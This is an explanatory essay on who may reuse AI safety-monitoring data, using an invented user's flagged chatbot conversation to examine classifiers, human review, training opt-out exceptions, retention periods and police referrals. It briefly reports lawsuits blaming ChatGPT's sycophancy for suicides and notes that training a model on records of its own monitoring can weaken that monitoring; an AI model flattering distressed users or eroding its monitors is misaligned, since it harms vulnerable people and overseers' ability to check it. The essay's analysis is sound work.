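# Who may reuse the data that AI safety monitoring collects

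## What AI safety monitoring collects and what counts as secondary use

In AI safety monitoring, software and human reviewers check how people use AI systems and what those systems do, to detect misuse, danger to people, or misbehaviour by the systems. The resulting records, called monitoring data, consist of stored conversations, scores, reviewers' notes, and logs of accounts and devices. Many people outside the team that collects this data may want it. A company can train its next model on it, a researcher can study it, and a detective or a plaintiff can ask for it. Whether such a later use is acceptable depends on what the company collected, what it told people at the time, and what authority it has for the new use. Doctors, lawyers and research ethicists argued over the same problem with medical records long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from those debates.

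In this invented case, a woman called Ruth tells a general-purpose chatbot at two in the morning that she has been thinking about killing herself. She blames a colleague, Peter, gives his full name and their employer's name, and writes that she would like him to suffer for what he did. She describes no plan and asks for no instructions. After twenty minutes she writes that she is tired and closes the app. By then the chatbot company's software has flagged the conversation.

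### From conversation to record

A classifier scans Ruth's messages first. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes classifiers as small AI models that scan active conversations. Several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). One might score Ruth's messages for suicide risk while another scores them for threats. Companies also use tools such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Reports from users can also start a review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

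Some responses are immediate and automatic. On Claude, a self-harm flag triggers a banner with helplines. Anthropic can also give the model extra instructions mid-conversation or stop it from answering.

The next stage is human review, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes for ChatGPT. Trained reviewers look at the flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system can detect a signal but miss what the person meant. They may dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. A limited subset of cases goes to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police where it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The criteria are flexible and do not require a user to have named a target, a method and a time, though Ruth has named a target.

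Other companies involve people later in the review. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its Azure cloud service, may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers when its software detects signs of abuse. AI models review the sample first, and employees review it only as necessary. For some approved customers, Microsoft stores nothing for human review and relies on automated checks alone.

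In all these arrangements, a flag changes how a conversation is handled. Safety reviewers never open most of the conversations that pass through the classifiers, but a flag can open a conversation to human readers and extend how long it is stored. The exchanges that people would most want to keep private are therefore among the most likely to be read and kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a strict version of this for some business customers, in which no employee can read a stored conversation by default, a flag can open it to a few approved reviewers, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

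### What each kind of record reveals

The transcript, meaning the stored text of what the user wrote and what the system answered or did, reveals the most, but it can mislead when part of it is missing. "And then what would happen?" can be a threat or idle curiosity, depending on the sentence it answers. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

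A flag is much shorter, often just a score and a category, and is easily mistaken for harmless metadata. Ruth's would label her account with a possible suicide risk and a possible threat to another person. The first label is a claim about her health, and the second is close to an accusation. She said neither in those words, and she may never learn that the labels exist. The flag can also outlast the text needed to check it, since Anthropic keeps a flagged conversation for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*.

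A flag that correctly describes a text is often wrong about the person who wrote it. Anthropic's self-harm classifier, for example, also flags fictional scenarios about suicide. This is reasonable if the only result is a banner with a phone number, but much less so if someone later reads the flag as a fact about the writer. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when dangerous conversations are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that a system must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of these conversations, and compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

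OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are hypothetical). Among a million users, it would flag 1,485 of the 1,500 in this group, along with 9,985 of the other 998,500. Only about 13% of the flagged users would be people the classifier was meant to find. Human review is meant to sort them out, so a flag that a reviewer has confirmed is much stronger evidence than a raw flag.

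Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, so some bans were mistakes. Readers can't work out an error rate for cases like Ruth's from these published figures, because the bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and most banned users never appealed.

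Reviewers' notes add a person's judgement about whether a threat was serious, and why. For Ruth, such a note would read much like an entry in a medical or personnel file, written by someone who has never met her. Software now writes similar notes. ChatGPT can carry "safety summaries" of earlier signs of self-harm or violence from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. The factuality score is good, but any inaccuracy matters if a summary is ever shared without the conversation it describes.

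Telemetry is the data recorded about a person's use of a system, apart from the content. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists internet addresses, times of access, device identifiers, the features a person uses and the general area the device connects from. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* also lists call and message logs, contacts and installed apps from the phone, as well as the "thinking steps" the model takes to reach an answer. For AI agents, telemetry also covers which tools the system called and in what order, which can help a company notice that the system itself has misbehaved. In Ruth's case, telemetry alone would show that someone on her phone was awake at two, probably at home, and wrote for twenty minutes. It can also link an unnamed transcript to her.

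### Purpose and consent

The primary purpose of data is the purpose they were collected for. Any other use is a secondary use, whether by the collector or by someone else. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, and much medical knowledge comes from the secondary use of hospital records. Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. This rule allows uses close to the original purpose, and European law has a test for whether a new use is close enough.

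The company stored Ruth's messages to answer her and, under its own terms, to watch for danger, so her transcript had more than one declared purpose from the start. The company created her flag only because it was looking for people who are at risk or pose a risk, so any other use of the flag is secondary.

Informed consent is agreement to a stated use by a person who knows what the use involves and is free to refuse it. Terms-of-service consent is the agreement that a company infers from a person's acceptance of its general terms, which the person probably did not read and perhaps accepted years earlier. This can fall far short of informed consent. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. Someone who works with the prompts said that users do not know this. One worker's opinion does not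 establish what users know, but it is hard to imagine that Ruth, at two in the morning, pictured a contractor reading her conversation.

Privacy settings limit only some uses of chat data. A user of Google's Gemini can turn off the setting that lets Google improve its AI with future chats, but Google still uses those chats, with the help of human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. Users commonly cannot turn off safety uses, so it matters a great deal which uses count as safety.

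De-identification means removing or altering details so that a record no longer readily points to a person, and it often takes the place of consent. The contractors in Cox's report see no usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Even without her username, Ruth's transcript contains Peter's name, their employer and the story of their quarrel, so anyone in their office could work out who wrote it. Linking a record back to its subject in this way is called re-identification.

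### Why "safety" is hard to bound

A company might use Ruth's conversation in four ways, all described as safety: to block her account, to train a better classifier on her messages, to publish a study of people who write to chatbots in distress, or to call the police.

Companies' own documents group such uses together. Google lists updating safety classifiers, doing research that benefits the public, and reviewing suspicious activity as part of keeping Gemini working, safe and reliable. OpenAI's European policy cites safety as a reason to train models, monitor content, alert the parents of teenagers and share data with authorities. Even the work that Cox describes is hard to classify. The contractors were there to improve the product, but part of their job was to reduce ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which several lawsuits blame for suicides.

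The four uses have little in common. Calling the police requires Ruth's identity and could change her life within the hour. Training a classifier doesn't require her name and isn't urgent, and it benefits strangers. A study makes some version of her night public. If the only test is whether a use serves safety, all four pass, and purpose limitation rules out none of them.

A company can write a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which an adult names a trusted contact. If the software detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and receives no transcript. If Ruth had signed up, her sister might have received an alert that night,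 but it would not have mentioned Peter.

### Who might want Ruth's record

| Who | What they would want it for | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team | To decide whether Ruth or Peter is in danger | Transcript, earlier flags, account details |
| Model trainers | A realistic example of despair mixed with anger | Transcript and flag, without her name |
| Researchers | One case among thousands | De-identified text, or only counts |
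| Police | To find her, or to prove a threat | Identity, location, full transcript |
| Litigants | To show what the company knew, and when | Everything, reviewers' notes above all |
| Her employer | To judge whether she is a risk at work | The flag might be enough |
| Advertisers | To reach someone sleepless and unhappy | A topic label and a device identifier |

If Ruth had written from a ChatGPT business account, her employer's administrators might be able to open the conversation without asking OpenAI. Google says that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and that it will announce any change, so advertising use remains possible.

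### Judging a new use

One way to sort these requests is contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and expanded in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. She defines privacy as the flow of information in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. A flow is described by its sender, its recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentially or under a court order. Changing any of these can turn a proper flow into a breach. For example, a patient can properly tell a doctor about their depression, but the doctor would breach the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer. A new flow that breaks existing norms is suspect, but its defenders can still justify it by showing that it serves the values of the setting better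 than the old norms did.

In Ruth's case, the theory clearly rules out the advertiser's use of her data and could allow the safety team's. Uses between these two are harder to judge because nobody has settled what kind of setting a chatbot is. Cox notes that people use ChatGPT as a therapist, a professional assistant or a digital friend. Under a therapist's norms, almost nobody else could read Ruth's conversations, while under those of an ordinary software product, the company's engineers could. Ruth and the company may sincerely assume different settings.

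The opposing view is that if reusing a record can prevent a death or an assault, no one needs to ask permission again, least of all from the person who may be dangerous. The law has long accepted a version of this view, even for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means breaking confidentiality. In 2016, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Barbara Sahakian made a related argument about medical research. When a study of health records places almost no burden on patients and could help many others, they argued, people have a duty of easy rescue, and researchers may sometimes proceed without consent.

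This argument weakens as the use of the data gets further from the harm. It is most persuasive on the night itself, when a reviewer believes that Ruth or Peter is in danger. It is weaker for a classifier that may help some unknown person next year, and weaker still for a published study. False alarms also count against it, since for every user in real danger the company may expose several who were writing fiction or venting. And people who expect to be reported may stop talking. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made this objection about patients, and if it holds for chatbot users, some of the harm that monitoring is meant to prevent will happen where no one can see it.

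People who hold either view have to consider Peter, who accepted no terms of service, received no notice and has no account from which to delete anything. Google acknowledges that it processes personal data about other people when a user supplies them, and OpenAI uploads the address books of users who choose to connect their contacts, including entries for people who have never used its services. Peter has more to gain than anyone from a timely warning. He also has a lot to lose if the record spreads, because it gives one side of a quarrel and names him in an unanswered accusation that he drove a colleague to despair. Even if Ruth gave fully informed consent to every use in the table, Peter would not have consented to any of them.

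## Flagged conversations as training material for safety systems

Suppose Ruth's chatbot was Claude, and that months before she wrote about Peter, she had used her privacy settings to opt out of having Anthropic train its models on her conversations. Anthropic promises to respect that choice for ordinary chats but makes an exception for chats flagged for safety review. Her opt-out would therefore not cover the flagged conversation about Peter, even though she would want it to cover that conversation most.

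The exception has to do with how classifiers are trained. Developers give a classifier many conversations, each with a label such as "threat" or "harmless", and adjust it until its output matches the labels. Staff can write the examples themselves or have another model write them. But real people misspell words, joke, switch languages and raise subjects indirectly, so a classifier trained only on invented threats may miss real ones. A company's best source of real examples is the set of conversations its classifiers have already flagged.

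### What the current policy allows

ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' policies, compared the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy. Under both, users can opt out of training, but Anthropic "will use" their conversations for model improvement anyway if the conversations are flagged for safety review. It may do so to get better at detecting harmful content, to enforce its policies, or to "advance AI safety research". The opt-out also doesn't cover conversations that users choose to report, for example through the feedback buttons. The changes that ConductAtlas found in the version dated September 10, 2026 concern users in Korea, and its automated summary of an October copy still lists the exception for flagged conversations.

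This wording does not require a person to confirm the flag before training begins. As ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Safety-Flagging Carve-Out* pointed out in May 2026, Anthropic's policy does not define what gets a conversation flagged, so users cannot work it out in advance.

Before it trains its safety models on a flagged conversation, Anthropic separates the text from the user's ID. It reserves the right to reconnect the two to enforce its terms, which requires keeping some link between them. The separation therefore hides Ruth's identity from the people who build the classifier, but the company could still identify her. It doesn't protect Peter, whose name is in the text itself. Anthropic does use automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), but the announcement gives no figures on how much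 they miss.

It is harder to tell which models Anthropic trains on the flagged text. The Non-User Privacy Policy, a companion document about training, lists conversations flagged for violating Anthropic's rules as a source of training data, alongside web pages and purchased datasets. Personal information from any of these sources may be used at any stage of training, from the initial training on huge amounts of text to the later training that makes the model helpful and safe. Anthropic may also reuse the material for newer models, and it describes the results as general-purpose models for tasks like conversation, writing and coding. Read on its own, the policy lets the company train Claude itself on flagged conversations, as well as the small classifiers that monitor Claude. The purposes listed in the main privacy policy may narrow that permission, but one of them, "AI safety research", is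 broad. Outsiders have no way to check how much of this training Anthropic actually does.

### How the exception grew

Anthropic has made an exception for safety work since early in its product's life. Its *Privacy Policy* (2023) stated that the company would usually train on de-identified personal data only with authorisation, but would use such data "without reference to you" to enforce its rules and to train classification models for trust and safety, the industry's name for policing misuse.

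Anthropic promised in its *Privacy Policy* (2024), in force from May 13 of that year, not to train on conversations unless the user opted in, the user reported the conversation, or a flag sent it for review. In the last case Anthropic could use the text to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules, including by "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". The policy also mentioned training "internal generative models", which write text rather than score it. By December 2024 Anthropic had reordered that phrase to make clear that the generative models were also for trust and safety. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from February 19, kept the exception for flagged conversations unchanged.

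On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced a larger change. It would train on consumer chats unless users turned the setting off. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services. Wheeler noted that Anthropic could still process flagged content from people who opted out. The phrase "advance AI safety research" was almost certainly added in the same revision, which took effect on October 8. The phrase is in the January 2026 text but not the February one, and Anthropic described the January revision as two minor updates about health data and regional notices.

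| In force from | Ordinary chats | Flagged chats, whatever the user's setting |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, 2023 | Training usually needs authorisation | May train trust and safety classifiers |
| May 13, 2024 | Training needs an opt-in | May improve detection and enforcement, including by training models for the safety team |
| October 8, 2025 | Training unless the user opts out | Will improve detection, enforce policies or advance AI safety research |
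| July 8, 2026 | Training unless the user opts out | Same purposes, with a broader description of what the systems flag |

Anthropic also made two smaller changes that matter. It used to write that it "may" use flagged chats and now writes that it "will". Until July 2026, it described the flagged text it uses for safety models as text that might violate its Usage Policy, but it now adds "harmful content". Ruth did not threaten anyone outright or ask for help in hurting anyone, so she could have argued that she broke no rule. That argument would not help her under the newer description, because a classifier could well mark talk of suicide as harmful content.

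A user who relied on Anthropic's own notices would have missed most of this. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarises each revision, but none of the summaries mentions the research purpose. The July 2026 summary tells users they "can control whether your conversations are used to improve Anthropic’s AI models", but doesn't mention flagged conversations. The specialists at ConductAtlas wrongly reported in their change log that the July version had expanded the exception, although their own comparison shows that the sentence creating it hardly changed.

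### How long the records last

Most of Anthropic's retention periods have changed, but those for flagged consumer chats have not. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older undated statement, already gives the current limits of two years for the text and seven for the classification scores. When that statement was written, the company deleted other consumer chats within 90 days and kept feedback for ten years. Now it removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, and keeps feedback for five years. The period for business customers' flagged chats has grown from 90 days to the same two years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

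If people allow training, Anthropic may keep their chats longer, for up to five years in de-identified form. A flag makes the biggest difference for people who refuse, because a chat that they could otherwise erase in a month can be kept for two years. The seven-year limit on scores probably has little to do with training, because a score can't be used to train a classifier without its text. The scores are more useful for recognising repeat offenders or following trends.

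The effects of training may last longer than even the two-year limit. Anthropic acknowledges that after a user changes the setting, their data stays in models it has already trained. Under its Non-User Privacy Policy, Anthropic also bases how long it keeps training data on how long the data is needed for future versions and how long the models trained on it stay in service, and neither period has a fixed end.

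Ruth might try to get around this by deleting the conversation or by using incognito mode from the start. Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats and not to use incognito chats to improve Claude. Neither promise mentions flags, and Anthropic reserves the right to keep any chat as needed to combat violations. Users therefore can't tell which rule applies to a chat that is both deleted and flagged.

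OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users opt out of training and offers temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training. It still keeps a copy of every temporary chat, including harmless ones, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for much longer. As of 2025, Google held Gemini chats for up to 72 hours even when users had turned off the activity setting, and it kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals.

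The widest comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman, Emily Capstick and colleagues (2025). It covers the privacy policies and related documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers coded each company's statements with a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. Some appeared to keep users' chats indefinitely.

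The word "appeared" is necessary because King and colleagues studied what companies publish, which can differ from what they do. They also found that the policies often left out essential information. Their finding on children matters for flagged chats because a child can't give informed consent to training, and a distressed fourteen-year-old is the kind of user a self-harm classifier should flag. Anthropic bars under-18s from Claude, but a child who lies about their age gets the same treatment as an adult until someone notices.

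### The people who read the examples

Training often requires people to decide what a good answer looks like or whether a flagged message really was a threat.

OpenAI's Project Lily employs hundreds of contractors. Cox revealed the programme on September 14, 2026, drawing on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors sometimes see a user's whole conversation, and one of their tasks is to train the chatbot not to present itself as human. OpenAI responded that it filters personal details, though it admits the filtering is imperfect. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

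Other outlets covered the story within two days, with different emphases. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) described the conversations as anonymised but reported in the same sentence that sensitive information may remain visible. Ferreira (2026), in *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, mentioned personal information in the headline. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, was calmer, noting that nobody had hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training large language models. He considered the program's size and its use of real chats to be the news, and traced the basis for it to OpenAI's own help article on model training. Because Cornelißen drew on Cox's report and Ferreira's headline includes the word "reportedly", the four reports should count as one piece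 of evidence. It is good evidence, since Cox saw the documents and OpenAI did not deny the programme.

Project Lily is product work, but flagged conversations need the same kind of attention before a company can reliably train a classifier on them. Training on raw flags reproduces the old classifier's mistakes in the new one, but checking the flags first means more people read conversations like Ruth's.

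### How many harmless chats lose the opt-out

A hypothetical example shows how much the exception can cover. Suppose people have 100 million chats with a chatbot, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, break the rules. A classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other chats.

It then flags 594,500 chats, of which 95,000 are real violations and 499,500 (about 84%) are harmless. If a flag is enough to trigger the exception, all of these chats lose the protection of the opt-out.

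Catching more violations would hardly help. If the classifier caught all 100,000, the share of flagged chats that are harmless would only fall to 83%. Reducing false alarms would help far more, because harmless chats outnumber violations a thousand to one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the classifier would flag 99,900 harmless chats, and their share of all flagged chats would drop to 51%.

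The rates in the example may be far too high or far too low, and a company may well send only some flagged chats for review. The example also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across users, which isn't true of real classifiers. A person who asks for recipes might never set off a false alarm, while a crime novelist, a nurse on a poisons ward or someone with long-term depression might set one off every week. Some of the people flagged most often have the best reasons to opt out, and the exception for flagged chats covers more of their conversations than other people's.

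### Whether the exception is justified

One argument for exempting flagged conversations from a training opt-out is that someone who plans to run scams with a chatbot can opt out as easily as anyone else, and has more reason to. If opting out removed their chats from the training data, safety classifiers would learn mostly from careless abusers and stay weak against careful ones. The burden on each innocent person also looks small. The company's software has already scanned the text to flag it, and nobody loses an account because a classifier was trained on their writing.

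False alarms can help train a classifier. It gets better at distinguishing a novelist writing about murder from a murderer when it is trained on chats it wrongly flagged, with the correct label attached. Anthropic made this point when it asked users to share their data in August 2025, promising that its detection systems would become "less likely to flag harmless conversations". On this view, the 499,500 innocent chats in the example are needed to reduce the number of false alarms next year, and people like Ruth would be among the first to benefit.

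These are good arguments for training on some flagged chats, but they don't show that a company needs flagged chats from people who opted out. Since October 2025 Anthropic has trained on the chats of consumers who leave the default training setting on, and some of those chats are flagged too. The exception adds only the flagged chats of people who opted out. How much these improve a classifier depends on how differently those people misuse the product. A company could measure the improvement by training one classifier with their chats and another without. A large improvement would make the exception much easier to defend. Anthropic has so far given its users the principle but hasn't given them such a figure.

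The argument about careful abusers also conflates two uses of the same text: stopping abuse and training models. Anthropic can scan a scammer's chats, ban the account and warn other companies without training a model on anything. It could still do all of this if users could opt out of training. The opt-out would make later safety systems somewhat less accurate, which is a real loss but much less urgent than failing to stop a fraud in progress.

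Anthropic does not promise in its published policies to tell users when a flag has overridden their setting. Users whose accounts it bans find out and can appeal, but someone like Ruth, whose account stays open, has no decision to appeal. She could write to the company and ask. Depending on where she lives, she may also have a legal right to object, though Anthropic may refuse if it has strong enough grounds. By then, Anthropic may have trained a model on her chat, and it does not offer to undo that training.

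The broadening of purpose is harder to excuse than the lack of notice. "Training models for use by our Trust and Safety team" set a clear limit, because one could ask which team used the model. "Advance AI safety research" is much less clear, especially at a company that opens its privacy policy by calling itself "an AI safety and research company". It could cover studying how people phrase dangerous requests, teaching Claude to refuse them, or training an experimental model to misbehave so that researchers can watch it. Some of this work is probably worth doing, but a person who would accept a better suicide classifier has not agreed to all of it, and she cannot tell from the phrase which uses are meant. Training a model on records of its own monitoring can also make later monitoring less informative.

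A narrower exception would keep most of the benefit. Anthropic could use violations that a reviewer has confirmed, whatever the user's setting, and use false alarms only from people who allow training. If a third of the false alarms in the invented example came from people who opted out, the company would lose 166,500 of them and could still learn from the other 333,000.

Reviewers would have to confirm which flagged chats are violations. If a third of all flagged chats came from people who opted out, that would mean reading about 198,000 chats, most of them harmless. Ruth might rather have a classifier learn from her chats unread than have a stranger read them to keep them out of its training data. Anthropic could have reviewers check only a sample, but the training set would be smaller. It could also leave chats in which people express suicidal thoughts out of the exception, since a person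 in despair is unlikely to be trying to evade the rules.

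## Disclosure of monitored conversations to police and courts

If the company trained a classifier on Ruth's conversation, the text would stay inside the company, but the company can also disclose it to others without her permission. The company may choose to refer a user to the police, a statute may require it to report what it has found, or a court may order it to hand over records.

The figures below show how often each happens at OpenAI. They come from the company's *Trust & transparency*, except the number of referrals, which is from an OpenAI post on October 30, 2026.

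| Disclosure | What starts it | Can the company refuse? | OpenAI's latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | The company's own judgement that someone is in danger | It need not refer anyone | Over 200 (July–September 2026) |
| Emergency request | Police believe a life is at risk | Yes | 28 (January–June 2026) |
| Child abuse report | The company learns of apparent abuse material | No | 126,597 (January–June 2026) |
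| Warrant, subpoena or similar order | A government investigation | Only by challenging it | 146 for content, 620 for other data (January–June 2026) |
| Civil discovery | A lawsuit | Only by persuading a judge | Not published |

In three months, OpenAI referred more cases to the police than it received government demands for content in the preceding six.

### OpenAI's rule for referrals

According to OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team would review the chats of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and OpenAI might go to the police if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It would not report users to the police for talking about harming themselves, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. OpenAI held to that position a week later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*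 (2025), although the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself had just sued the company.

The rule angered many users, some of whom had not realised that OpenAI scanned their chats, Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. For *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, the German technology site heise online asked whether the scanning covered paying customers who had opted out of training, and whether OpenAI would contact the police where the user lives or where the company is based. OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared. The case of the Brazilian farmer later partly answered the second question, since OpenAI went to the FBI and left it to pass the information on.

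OpenAI soon made an exception for teenagers. With the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, it could alert parents to signs of self-harm. It could also alert the police if it saw an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, and the company had banned the account in June 2025. According to AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats*, a summary of a story the Wall Street Journal broke, staff discussed whether to tell the police and decided against it. OpenAI said it had seen no credible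 or imminent plan, so the case fell short of its threshold for telling them. It contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

Most of the criticism concerned the threshold, but the ban deserves as much attention. After the ban, OpenAI could no longer learn what the shooter was thinking from that account, and nobody else knew the shooter needed watching. The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

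Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and set up a direct contact with the national police. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. On April 28 OpenAI published the flexible criteria that its reviewers now apply. In August 2025 it had written that it "may" refer a case, but it now wrote that "we notify law enforcement". It also replaced "serious physical harm" with "harm to others". The risk still had to be imminent, and now it had to be credible as well.

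Harrison Dupré criticised the post the next day in *Too Little, Too Late*, as victims' families were suing OpenAI. The families allege that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

It is easy to write a rule that would have covered a known case. To judge OpenAI's April 2026 rule, the public would need to know how many other accounts the company banned for violent content in 2025, how many of those it would now refer to police, and how many of the owners went on to hurt someone. Ruth would probably not have met the August 2025 test. Under the April 2026 rule, a reviewer could decide either way, because she named Peter and wanted him to suffer but never wrote that she would act on this.

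In the October post that reported the 200 referrals, OpenAI also announced measures that stop short of contacting the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026).

That number is hard to interpret because, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) pointed out, the post gives no breakdown. Readers can't tell which countries' police received the referrals, how many led to charges, or whether 200 is more than in the previous quarter, as Rijo noted. OpenAI claims that its referrals help disrupt violent plots and links to news reports about two cases as evidence, the Brazilian farmer's and a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The farmer's lawyer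 denies that his client is guilty. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

### The Florida arrest

Anthropic also refers users to the police. According to an arrest report, a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Claude on September 26, 2026, that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, a human team reviewed them and reported them to the police, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. She later said she uses AI like a diary.

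A Florida woman faces a felony charge that carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*. Dellinger reports that the messages were sent at 5:10 one morning and 1:07 the next. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

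Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not confirmed the case, so the public account comes from the investigators, who chose which messages to quote. If the quotations are accurate, it is still a much clearer case for referral than Ruth's, because the woman named a target, said she was about to act and mentioned a weapon.

The charge falls under a Florida statute that covers written threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A paper diary in a drawer would not normally qualify, but a chat with Claude arguably does, partly because Anthropic's reviewers may read it. Prosecutors could then use the existence of safety monitoring to prove part of the crime that the monitoring uncovered. Her lawyer could reply that she had no idea a person would see the chat, as her calling it a diary suggests.

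### The emergency exception in US law

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from revealing the contents. One exception lets a provider give contents to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers only communications relating to the emergency. A similar exception covers account records.

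The emergency exception permits a company to disclose data but does not require it to, so the company can refuse a police request. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. A company that relies on the exception in good faith has a defence if the user later sues. When a company does not disclose data under the exception, police need legal process, typically a subpoena for basic account details and a warrant for content. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) follows the same division.

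Anthropic's privacy policy goes further. Constantin quotes a clause that allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to a person "or to property", while the Act's emergency exception does not mention property. This clause applies when Anthropic initiates the disclosure. When a government asks for data without legal process, Anthropic requires an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, which is a narrower test.

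Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computer storage, and how well it protects chatbot users is debatable. Its protection of stored data depends partly on the provider not being authorized to access the contents for purposes other than providing storage or computer processing. A company whose terms let it read chats to train models may have put those chats outside this part of the Act. A provider may also disclose content with the user's lawful consent, and a company could argue that users consented by accepting its terms. If courts agree, users will lose legal protection that few of them know they have when they accept such terms.

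### How far the comparison with therapists holds

The Act does not penalise a company for not disclosing conversations. The Tumbler Ridge families still want courts to hold OpenAI responsible. The obvious precedent is *Tarasoff*, which established a therapist's duty to protect people a patient threatens.

*Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for police referrals because the police had been told about the threat. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist reported him to the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. Under the court's ruling, a therapist may have to warn the victim directly, while OpenAI's April 2026 rule provides only for telling the police. If a reviewer judged Ruth's messages serious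 enough to report, Peter might hear about them from a detective, or he might never be told.

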